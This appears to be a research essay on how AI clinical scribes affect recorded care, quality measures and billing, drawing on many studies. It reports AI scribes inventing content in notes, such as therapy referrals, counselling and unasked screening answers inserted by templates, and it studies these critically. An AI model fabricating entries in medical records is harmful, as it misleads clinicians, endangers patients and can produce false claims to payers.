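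The 17% is the closest figure these studies have for r. If scribes omit counselling as often as they omit everything else, they record about 83% of it. The commission figure is much less useful for estimating f, because a checklist of what happened in a visit doesn't list alcohol counselling that didn't happen. Graders using it therefore have no systematic way to count notes that invent some.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by employees of Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe. They ran 25 transcripts of primary care consultations through 18 versions of a GPT-4 set-up. Fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes sentence by sentence, and labelled 1.47% of the sentences in the notes as hallucinations and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts as omissions.

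There were 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, or about nine to one. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because it is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes. The gap in counts is narrower for errors that could change a diagnosis or treatment, with 286 omissions and 84 hallucinations. Hallucinations appeared mainly in the plan section, where a doctor would often record advice to drink less.

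Here are the four studies together:

| Study | AI drafts | Who looked for errors | Omissions | Additions | Omissions per addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, real visits | Physicians who saw the patients | 64 | 74 | 0.9 |
| Biro and colleagues | 44, re-enacted visits | Residents who read the doctor's lines | 88 | 10 | 9 |
| Anderson and colleagues, commercial scribes | 56, simulated visits | Graders with a checklist | 17% of elements | 1.6% of elements | 10 |
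| Asgari and colleagues | 450, simulated visits | Doctors with the transcript | 1,712 sentences | 191 sentences | 9 |

The three simulated tests gave surprisingly similar results, given how much their counting methods differed. UC Davis is the exception, probably because its physicians had to remember what was missing, and because the form covered only things they would have written down themselves. Limiting the form this way helps in judging a change in score, because it compares the draft with the physician's usual note. But the form didn't record how often the draft contained something true that the physician would have left out.

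Other counts don't fit the nine-to-one pattern either. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings in Fox and colleagues' audit. Fox and colleagues also describe a vendor's preprint on 385 consultations, in which an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the AI notes and clinicians working unaided flagged 6.2%.

Most of these scribes are also old. The GPT-4 model dates from June 2023, and the products in the other three studies date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well omit and invent less, but Fox and colleagues tested scribes in the summer of 2026 and still found many errors.

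### Ontario's approved scribes

The Canadian province of Ontario tested scribes before approving 20 of them for doctors to buy. Its purchasing agency sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) went through their comments and found errors in the notes from all 20 products:

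- Nine products invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the statement that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures count products, and a product is more likely to fail at least once in two notes than in one. If the six products are among the 17, then 23 of the 40 notes (58%) missed mental-health details. Between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained something invented.

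The vendors produced the notes on their own premises instead of in front of the evaluators. They signed statements that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor warned that vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the output. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the approval score and had no minimum, so a scribe could be approved with zero points for accuracy.

Additions and omissions in AI notes could both affect a measure of depression care. An invented therapy referral might earn the clinic credit for follow-up that the patient never got. If a note omits a conversation about low mood, the clinic could lose credit, but its score could also rise if the omission keeps a patient who got no follow-up out of the denominator.

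### AI notes beside human notes

Comparing AI notes with human notes on the same visits helps predict how scores will change. The largest comparison comes from the Veterans Health Administration, where Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to HealthDay (2026), the human notes scored higher in every case. In a case of back pain, they scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. The AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale.

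Some of the test conditions favored the human note-takers over the software. Federal Practitioner, a trade publication, reports that one case had background noise and another had speech through a medical mask, and that the gaps between the AI and human notes were wider in those cases. The human note-takers were physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), but they had no patient in front of them and weren't working in a real clinic. Working doctors leave out a lot more than someone whose only task is to write up a recording.

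A much smaller trial used clinicians' ordinary notes and got the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair written by the clinician and the AI scribe for the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The sample is very small, but the comparison with clinicians' ordinary notes is the one that matters for a clinic's score.

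Palm and colleagues compared Suki's AI scribe with specialists working from the same recordings and found a similar trade-off. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each note found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes (p = 0.01). But they rated the AI notes more thorough and preferred them more often, by 47% to 39%.

The hallucination figure comes from a single yes-or-no question about the whole note, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure a change in f, but its direction is still informative. A scribe that is more thorough than the doctor and also invents more will probably raise both r and f, which both increase the score. The raw counts of omissions suggest the opposite.

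### When omissions and additions cancel out

Suppose a scribe does record less real counselling than the doctors used to, but also invents some. The formula for the measured rate, M = C × r + (1 − C) × f, shows which effect wins. If delivered care, C, stays the same, a fall in r subtracts C × (fall in r) from the score, and a rise in f adds (1 − C) × (rise in f). The score is unchanged when these are equal:

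C × (fall in r) = (1 − C) × (rise in f)

If only 20% of eligible patients receive counselling, an 8-point fall in r lowers the clinic's score by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points, and a 2-point rise in f raises it by the same amount (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). In a sample of 356 patients, about 71 would have had counselling and 285 would not. The fall in r would leave about six real conversations out of the notes, and the rise in f would add about six that never happened. The clinic would report the same score, with about twelve more charts wrong.

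The rise in f that cancels an 8-point fall in r depends heavily on how much counselling the clinic provides:

| Patients who receive counselling (C) | Rise in f that cancels an 8-point fall in r |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2 points |
| 50% | 8 points |
| 80% | 32 points |

At a clinic that counsels most of its patients, AI notes would have to invent counseling at an implausibly high rate to offset the counseling they omit, but at a clinic that counsels few, a rate low enough for most reviewers to consider excellent would offset the omissions.

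The 17% from Anderson and colleagues means that r is 83% with the scribe. It can't be used in this formula as the fall in r, because whether r fell depends on what it was before. For the English GPs who recorded 29% of their discussions of alcohol, 83% would be a large rise.

If 60% of patients received care, the VA clinics that actors visited, with an r of 70% and an f of 19%, would score about 50%. A scribe with an r of 83% and no false credit would also score about 50%, and any false credit would raise the score. The figures come from different decades and kinds of care, so the close match is a coincidence. Even so, a scribe could omit a sixth of what happens in a visit without lowering the score.

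### Whether the counts can predict a change

The published counts can't be used to predict whether the score on a particular measure will rise or fall, because they pool allergies, drug doses, symptoms and advice. None of these studies reports r and f for counselling. A scribe that omits 17% of items overall might omit a much larger or smaller share of the brief remarks about drinking at the end of a visit.

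Most of the studies are also too small to detect the rates that matter. Biro and colleagues, for example, examined 44 drafts. If 20% of those visits had included alcohol counselling, about 35 drafts should have recorded none. If the AI invented counselling in 2% of such cases (f = 2%), there would be a roughly even chance that none of the 35 drafts contained invented counselling.

The error counts also come from drafts, while quality scores come from signed notes. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-scribe study, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". Biro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may catch additions more easily than omissions, because they can read added text but have to remember what was left out. If they are right, editing would remove more false credit than it restores in missing credit, and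 signed notes would score lower than the drafts' error counts imply.

The doctors' earlier notes probably matter more than any of this. The score will probably rise where doctors used to leave out most of their counselling, but a scribe that records only what is said could lower it sharply where a template or reminder already put the counselling sentence in nearly every chart. In the VA's alcohol programme, 83% of the men had documented counselling in 2012 and 70% reported receiving it. If those reports were correct, a scribe with an r of 83% and no false credit would have cut the documented rate to about 58%, with no change in care.

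## Templates, prompts and the clinician's signature

A template shapes what an AI scribe writes, and a prompt may be used to request more content. A clinician then reviews the draft before signing the note.

### What a template writes when nobody raised the subject

A template is a list of headings with instructions for filling them in. Suppose a clinic puts the heading "Falls risk" in its template for older patients, and a doctor forgets to ask about falls. The draft then depends on the instruction under the heading:

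| Instruction | What the draft contains | Effect on the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Whatever the model writes under the heading | Possibly an invented answer |
| If nobody mentioned falls, write "Denies falls" | "Denies falls" | A false screening for every patient whom nobody asked |
| If nobody mentioned falls, delete the row | Nothing about falls | No false credit, but the gap is easy to overlook |
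| If nobody mentioned falls, write "Not discussed" | "Falls risk: not discussed" | No false credit, and staff can see the gap |

The second instruction sets the draft's false-credit rate, f, at 100% for any measure that accepts the sentence, even if the model makes no mistakes.

Microsoft's guide to templates in Dragon Copilot, its AI scribe, explains how to fill an empty section with standard statements "even if they weren't mentioned during the recording". In the guide's example, the scribe enters "Normal" for general appearance and "Within normal limits" for vital signs if nobody mentions them. Clinics can also add fixed text to every note, such as a statement that the clinician discussed risks and benefits with the patient.

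The guide's sample template for allergies is even closer to a counselling measure. If the patient has a food allergy, the template adds a sentence saying the patient received a handout about it. The allergy alone triggers this sentence, whether or not anyone gave out a handout. A clinic could write a similar rule for alcohol that adds "Counselled on alcohol use" whenever a patient screens positive.

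Dragon Copilot also allows the stricter design. A sample treatment section in the same guide includes an instruction to list any lifestyle counselling and delete the row if there was none. Microsoft's *How to edit default customizable templates* describes deleting an empty row as a common instruction. Whoever writes the template therefore partly determines whether the software invents a handout or records nothing.

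The template in Nextvisit's *Custom Template Guide*, whose samples are for mental health care, omits some missing information and replaces other missing information with default text. If there are no questionnaire scores, it leaves out their section. But if nobody mentions suicide, the default text is "No suicidal or homicidal ideation". The note could therefore appear to rule out suicidal thoughts in a patient whom nobody asked about them. If the clinician prescribes no medication, the template has the model write that medications "were considered and determined not needed at this visit". It also bars the model from writing that no medications were discussed, even though that may be accurate.

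Some defaults are defensible. A psychiatrist can see that a patient is well groomed without saying so aloud, and typing it every time wastes effort. But a clinician can't tell whether a patient has fallen or has thought about suicide without asking, so a default answer to a question is much riskier than a default description of something the clinician almost always sees.

Clinicians' own habits can also become rules. Commure's *Custom Formatting* offers "Always document the general exam" as a sample instruction. Commure says its scribe also learns from clinicians' edits and suggests new rules to reduce future edits. If a clinician often added a true sentence about counselling by hand, the software might suggest adding it automatically. The clinician has to accept the suggestion, but after that the sentence could appear in notes for visits that included no counselling.

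Central control of templates can prevent false credit or spread it. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, studied a pilot in the English health service by interviewing 45 people and observing for 16 hours. A supplier said that clinicians kept wanting to adjust their prompts, but the organisation refused because it hadn't approved the wording. Requiring approval could stop one doctor from adding an automatic counselling sentence, but an organisation that approved a bad sentence would put it in everyone's notes. Primary care staff also wanted notes to contain the right terms for the Quality and Outcomes Framework, England's payment scheme. That request is legitimate if the care took place, but a template that inserted the terms regardless would create false credit.

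### Prompts during and after the visit

A prompt such as "Falls not yet asked about", shown while the patient is still in the room, can lead the doctor to ask about falls, which raises delivered care, C. Once the patient has gone home, a prompt such as "Add counselling statement" can only change the record, unless someone calls the patient.

According to company claims reported in the trade publication HIT Consultant, Abridge's software suggests discussion topics during the visit and afterwards lets clinicians tell an AI agent to refine the draft note before they sign it. The article doesn't describe either tool as a way to raise quality scores, but a clinician could use both for that purpose.

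In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, the AI scribe prompted clinicians about assessments they had missed, including risk assessments. The researchers describe this as a potential safety net. Their study collected opinions about simulated consultations, so it doesn't show that the prompts improved care. A clinician could also respond to a prompt by hurriedly asking "Any falls?" as the patient leaves, which would satisfy a loosely written measure but help the patient very little.

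Editing after the visit can still make the record more accurate. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge at the University of California, Irvine. Some said drafts left out screening questions with negative answers, or inconsistently captured the functional assessments in Medicare's annual wellness visits. Rheumatologists said drafts often reduced counselling to a vague mention of "risks". Clinicians described adding back what they had discussed, which raises the recording rate, r.

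One clinician told Guo and colleagues that they added detail to notes partly because it helped to justify the level of visit they billed. The clinicians described adding details from real conversations, but nobody compared their additions with the recordings.

The wording of a prompt shown to the doctor after the visit probably matters a great deal. "Add counselling statement" implies that counselling took place. "The transcript contains no counselling. Did you give any?" lets the doctor answer no, and the clinic can use those answers to list patients to call. The VA's alcohol reminder combined a prompt for the conversation with ready-made text for the chart, which is one reason it is hard to tell how much of the later rise in documentation was new care.

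### Nursing tools that fill in fields

Hospital nurses record much of their work in flowsheets, which are grids of structured fields for things like pain scores, fluid intake and safety checks. A scribe that fills in these fields can therefore affect a quality score more directly than one that writes prose.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a nursing version of Dragon Copilot, which it called the first generally available commercial product of its kind. Nurses speak their observations, and the software drafts flowsheet entries. Microsoft's *Overview of the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses* lists flowsheets for daily care and safety, restraints, and CIWA-Ar, a scale for alcohol withdrawal. Some hospitals may also have templates for screenings, admission and discharge. Microsoft has since claimed that the product covers every flowsheet template in the departments it supports.

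The overview suggests that nurses also use the tool in the hallway to add details they forgot or didn't want to say in front of the patient. This is a sensible way to record a silent observation, but it means that a recording of a nurse saying "fall risk assessed" doesn't prove that the nurse assessed anyone. The entry could be false even if the scribe transcribed the words perfectly.

Defaults are also a risk. Nurses can use macros, which fill in a set of standard values at once. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives the example of a macro that describes a bandage as clean, dry and intact. The default is replaced if the nurse says the bandage is soiled, but it presumably remains if the nurse forgets to mention the bandage.

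Nurses can check draft values against highlighted source text, but those highlights disappear once they file the values. According to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025), filed values then behave like any others, although a manager may be able to trace a value's source through the records system. Managers can't read a nurse's transcripts. Their dashboard shows the number of recordings, clicks saved and cells filled, which measure use rather than accuracy.

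Other vendors, including Ambience Healthcare (*Building with Nurses for Nurses*), sell similar tools. Abridge says its latest nursing system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4, drafts about 30–40% more flowsheet fields from bedside conversations. More completed fields could mean fewer omissions, more unsupported entries or both. *KLAS Research Releases 2026 First Look Report on Abridge Ambient AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports a customer score of 94.3 out of 100 for Abridge's nursing tool, based on only nine people at six organisations. It is too early to say how accurately these tools fill in risk assessments.

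### How much clinicians change before signing

Fox and colleagues note that the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. In the available studies, what clinicians do before they sign varies widely.

At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues obtained the vendor's editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found a small group of clinicians who edited very little and another group who edited heavily.

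A physician may have read a note even if they didn't edit it. UC Davis physicians rated 356 drafts and found no errors they considered a concern in 68% of them. A physician could therefore leave 15% of notes unedited and still correct every error that mattered.

Clinicians' deletions are more informative, because a false statement usually stays in the note unless someone deletes or changes it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes by 20 doctors. The doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. In total they added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, a ratio of about eight to one. They mostly used review to fill gaps. The drafts may have had more gaps than false statements, so the figures don't show how many errors the doctors missed.

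Clinicians remove some unsupported statements from AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians and counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Some of the edits removed symptoms that had no basis in the visit. But the study included only edited notes, and it didn't count the false statements that clinicians left in.

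### Whether clinicians catch false statements

Clinicians can reply that they know what they did in the visit and can delete a false line in seconds. In the emergency department study, reading all the AI-written text would take an estimated 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds per note, which is a small task for a doctor who was at the visit.

Some evidence supports this reply. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often makes a sentence look wrong, while a language model's false sentence about counselling can look ordinary. The review also reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, much longer than it takes to read one.

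The closest experiment with planted errors, a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, used draft replies to patients' messages rather than clinical notes. It was separate from their test of scribes on re-enacted visits. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages, with errors in four of the drafts. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately.

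Doctors might be better at reviewing AI-drafted visit notes than AI-drafted replies to messages, because they remember the visit, whereas a reply may require checking facts in the chart. No comparable experiment with visit notes appears to exist. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, October 2026) calls it "an open empirical question" how clinicians who review an AI-written account of a visit are affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook evidence against it.

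Evidence from other tasks suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They could check the suggestion against the image, just as a doctor can check a note against their memory of the visit. But interpreting a mammogram is harder than remembering whether you talked about alcohol, so the drop may be much smaller for notes.

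Physicians may edit a polished hospital summary less even when it needs more checking, so a low rate of editing is not a reliable sign of quality. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited an average of 31.5% of each AI-written summary and 44.8% of each physician-written one. Yet Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI versions.

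The reply also holds only if clinicians delete the false lines they notice. A busy doctor has little reason to remove an invented sentence that seems harmless, as the advice on substance abuse did to a UC Davis physician. If the sentence earns credit, the clinic has a reason to keep it. False counselling could therefore be more likely than a wrong drug dose to survive review, even though it is just as easy to recognise.

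Review can also raise a score honestly. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 eligible patients and counsels 600 of them. Its scribe records 83% of the counselling, in line with the omission rate of commercial scribes in one simulated test, and invents counselling for 5% of the other 400 patients. The draft notes contain 498 true entries and 20 false ones. The score then depends on how the doctors review them:

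| What the doctors do | True entries | False entries | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign without changes | 498 | 20 | 51.8% |
| Delete every false entry | 498 | 0 | 49.8% |
| Delete every false entry and restore half the omissions | 549 | 0 | 54.9% |
| Restore half the omissions but leave the false entries | 549 | 20 | 56.9% |

The most accurate notes produce a higher score than the unedited drafts, so a rise after editing isn't evidence of exaggeration. But the doctors who look only for missing credit get the highest score.

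### Who answers for a false signed entry

Healthcare Dive reports that, according to legal and industry experts, a clinician who signs a false note is responsible for it, whether a person or a model drafted it. It also reports that there are no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer quoted in the article, cautions that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because lawsuits can take a long time to become visible. Microsoft likewise says in its nursing FAQ that the clinician is "solely responsible" for reviewing and filing content, but this is a vendor's description of its product and doesn't settle what a court would decide.

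To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that careless treatment caused harm, so a false entry alone isn't enough. If a note wrongly says that a patient denied suicidal thoughts, and the next clinician relies on it and doesn't ask, the link between the entry and any harm could be direct. It would be much harder to prove that the lack of a five-minute talk about alcohol caused a patient's liver disease. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a hospital may have to pay as well. A vendor's liability could depend on its contract, the defect in its product and state law.

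When the money comes from the government, the federal False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for it, causes someone else to submit one, or knowingly uses a false record that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. The penalties include up to three times the government's losses, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered.

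Under this standard, a doctor who overlooks one invented sentence has probably made an honest mistake. A clinic that knows its template adds counselling to every positive screen, and reports those patients as counselled anyway, is in a much weaker position. The federal rules for MIPS, Medicare's payment scheme for clinicians, require those who submit data to certify that it is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The false statement must also be material to payment. The Supreme Court called this requirement demanding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), and a few false entries that leave a clinic's payment unchanged might not meet it.

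Vendors can be liable too, if they knowingly cause false claims. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a maker of electronic health records, agreed to pay $155 million to settle US Justice Department allegations that it had misrepresented its software's capabilities, causing doctors who used it to submit false claims for federal incentive payments. Practice Fusion, another records company, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, partly over allegations that it took kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for prompts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. Neither case involved an AI scribe, but both show that a clinician's responsibility for the final decision doesn't necessarily protect the company that designed the software.

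## What changed in care and records after AI scribes arrived

If an AI scribe leads doctors to give more care, some of the increase should show up outside the notes, for example in prescriptions and referrals. These will stay much the same if the scribe only makes the notes fuller. Most studies of scribes have looked at clinicians' documentation time, billing and feelings about their work, but one large study compared what the notes contained with what doctors did at the same visits.

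### Depression at annual visits

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual visits at two large health systems in eastern Massachusetts. A quarter of the notes came from visits with an AI scribe. The rest came from visits with a human scribe, with no scribe in the same period, or with no scribe in the year before. The researchers matched the four groups on age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnoses.

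Patients in all four groups averaged 1.2 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. About 5% of patients scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression. Differences between the groups' notes are therefore unlikely to reflect large differences in depression.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas. AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. The table includes one of these areas, negative emotions such as anxiety.

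| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average note length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Average negative emotion score | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis code | 447 | 587 | 604 | 535 |
| Visits with an antidepressant prescription | 275 | 313 | 317 | 319 |
| Visits with a behavioural health referral | 151 | 133 | 150 | 113 |
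| Visits with any of the three | 708 (14%) | 843 (17%) | 855 (17%) | 805 (16%) |
| Visits with a prescription or referral but no code | 261 | 256 | 251 | 270 |

Each group had about 5,075 visits. The last row is the visits with any of the three outcomes minus the visits with a diagnosis code.

Doctors with an AI scribe were less likely to diagnose depression, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds were 0.83 times those of unscribed visits in the same period (95% interval 0.72 to 0.95). Human scribes made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.97, 0.85 to 1.11). The researchers had expected AI scribes to increase both documentation of symptoms and treatment.

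Nearly all of the gap is in diagnosis codes. The AI group had 157 fewer visits with a code than the unscribed group, but almost the same number with a prescription or referral and no code. Neither prescriptions nor referrals differed significantly between the groups, but prescriptions were 13% lower with AI scribes, so the study can't rule out a modest fall in treatment.

A diagnosis code is part of the record, so a missing code doesn't prove that a patient went without care. Most of these patients had few current symptoms, and an earlier depression diagnosis was by far the strongest predictor of the combined outcome. Doctors probably entered many of the codes at yearly visits to list a long-standing condition again. Those using an AI scribe may have done so less often because the text of the note already described the condition.

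The groups also differed at the start, despite the matching. In the AI group, 17% of patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% in the group without scribes, a difference of 129 patients. The published figures imply that about 60% of patients with an earlier code had one of the three outcomes, compared with 6% or 7% of other patients. At those rates, the difference in earlier codes would explain nearly half of the gap in outcomes between the groups. The odds ratio of 0.83 accounts for this difference.

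The study doesn't account for differences between doctors. AI scribes weren't assigned at random, and the researchers had no data on individual clinicians. Doctors who adopted scribes early may already have coded depression less often. Castro and colleagues suggest that automation might make clinicians less active, much as autopilot has eroded some pilots' skills, but they didn't test this explanation.

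### Fuller notes and false entries

The Massachusetts study is good evidence that notes can contain more about a problem without doctors treating it more often. A quality measure that gave credit for documenting symptoms could have risen at these clinics with no increase in prescriptions or referrals. But the study didn't count counselling, so doctors may have talked more about mood with patients who didn't need a drug or a specialist.

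The study can't show whether the additional symptoms were real, because the researchers had no recordings to compare with the notes. Patients may have mentioned symptoms that busy doctors without a scribe would have left out. The AI scribes may also have invented some, or turned a casual remark about being exhausted into a symptom. More complete notes and more false entries would both raise GPT-4o's ratings.

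GPT-4o could also have rated the same symptoms higher because of how an AI scribe describes them. Length alone doesn't explain the higher ratings, since the human scribes wrote longer notes that scored lower. The researchers identified AI-scribed notes by a statement that the patient had consented to the technology. Any AI-drafted notes without that statement would have ended up in a comparison group and made the differences look smaller.

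AI scribes can make notes longer or shorter. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which notes were longer with an AI scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study in which emergency department notes were shorter with one. A shorter note may have dropped repetition or important information.

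### The gap in research on quality scores

Searches of PubMed and the web found no study that reported a clinic's screening, counselling or falls scores before and after it adopted AI scribes, and none that compared those scores with independently observed care. There are therefore no published figures on whether scribes have raised or lowered these scores, or whether any change reflected the care patients received.

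Ekstrom points out that existing methods of evaluating scribes focus on time and satisfaction and systematically leave quality of care unmeasured. For example, a recent hospital before-and-after study, listed in Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), assessed documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients.

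The first half of this gap should be fairly easy to fill. Clinics already calculate quality scores every year, and many health systems introduced scribes to different doctors at different times. Researchers could compare score changes between doctors who had a scribe and doctors still waiting for one, as they have done with billing. This comparison would show whether scribes change the score, but not whether they change delivered care, the recording rate or the false-credit rate.

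### Billing codes and recorded diagnoses

A fuller note can justify a higher fee, just as it can earn credit on a quality measure. American insurers commonly price doctors' work in relative value units (RVUs) and assign more of them to a long, complex visit than to a short, simple one.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Compared with non-adopters, adopters gained 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) a week (95% interval 0.86 to 2.75) and 0.80 visits a week. UCSF describes the rise in visits as 2.8%, which implies about 29 visits a week per physician. Adopters also billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit, or a little over one RVU a week. Higher billing per visit therefore seems to have contributed about as much as the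 extra visits.

In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied the introduction of Abridge's scribe at a large academic health network and found a much larger gain of about 35 RVUs per physician per month. They also found five or six more visits and about three more visits billed at the two highest levels. They describe the RVU gain as 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of that figure.

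Aslim and colleagues also state that the high-level visits reflect care that doctors delivered, but they didn't compare the bills with the visits. The increase may come from doctors having more visits overall, rather than from a shift towards complex ones. If half of a doctor's visits were already at the top two levels, five or six more visits would normally include about three high-level ones. The extra visits also don't explain the whole gain in RVUs, because six visits at 2.80 RVUs each, the paper's figure for a long and complex visit, would add only about 17.

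The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, found that one health system gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). The table compares the four estimates, with RVUs converted to dollars at the Medicare rate that Holmgren and colleagues used.

| Source | Setting | Extra billing per clinician per month |
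| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Five academic centres | $167 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | UCSF, one of those five centres | About $250 |
| Bruce | One health system | $1,004 |
| Aslim and colleagues | One academic network | About $1,130 |

All four estimates show an increase, though they aren't fully comparable, partly because the first covers only standard visit fees. The increase can also occur when a person finalises the AI's draft. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a Massachusetts programme that combined AI with human scribes, in which 66 volunteer clinicians billed 12.1% more RVUs by day 50.

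### Accurate capture or inflation

Higher billing with an AI scribe may be correct. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Riverside Health, a Virginia health system, attributes its higher coding to more complete notes. Clinicians there had often written their notes long after the appointment and couldn't bill for what they had forgotten. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, also regard under-documentation as common. They cite a rise from 3.0 to 4.1 diagnoses per visit at Texas Oncology. They also cite a 14% rise at Riverside in recorded diagnoses that increase payments to Medicare Advantage plans, a figure that comes from Abridge, the company that sells the scribe.

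The best evidence that AI scribes help record diagnoses accurately comes from a randomised trial with 66 practitioners and 71,487 notes. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, professional coders found that diagnosis codes improved significantly with the AI scribe. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the scribe users were already better coders. But professional coders normally judge a code by whether the note supports it, so they could approve a code based on a sentence the scribe invented. The same problem applies to the finding at UCSF that insurers denied claims no more often after doctors adopted scribes.

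The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, estimates that AI-assisted coding by hospitals added $942 million to costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). The association found a sharp rise in patients recorded as having complex conditions but no evidence that their care had changed, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *研究：美国医院用AI写病历，保险公司两年多掏9.42亿美元*). Notes in Massachusetts similarly recorded more symptoms without more treatment. But the association's analysis covers AI coding tools in general, not just scribes, and insurers have an interest in showing that hospitals overcharge. Hospitals may also have been treating complex conditions all along without coding them.

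Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six health systems that adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. The analysis has no comparison group, and much of the period came before scribes were common. It also spans 2021, when new rules changed how doctors choose a billing level. In physicians' offices generally, one of the higher codes for established patients also rose, from 38.5% of visits in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

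Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation, because it would take a conspiracy between vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. That may be right, but a default sentence in a widely used template could still inflate codes at many hospitals without anyone intending to deceive an insurer.

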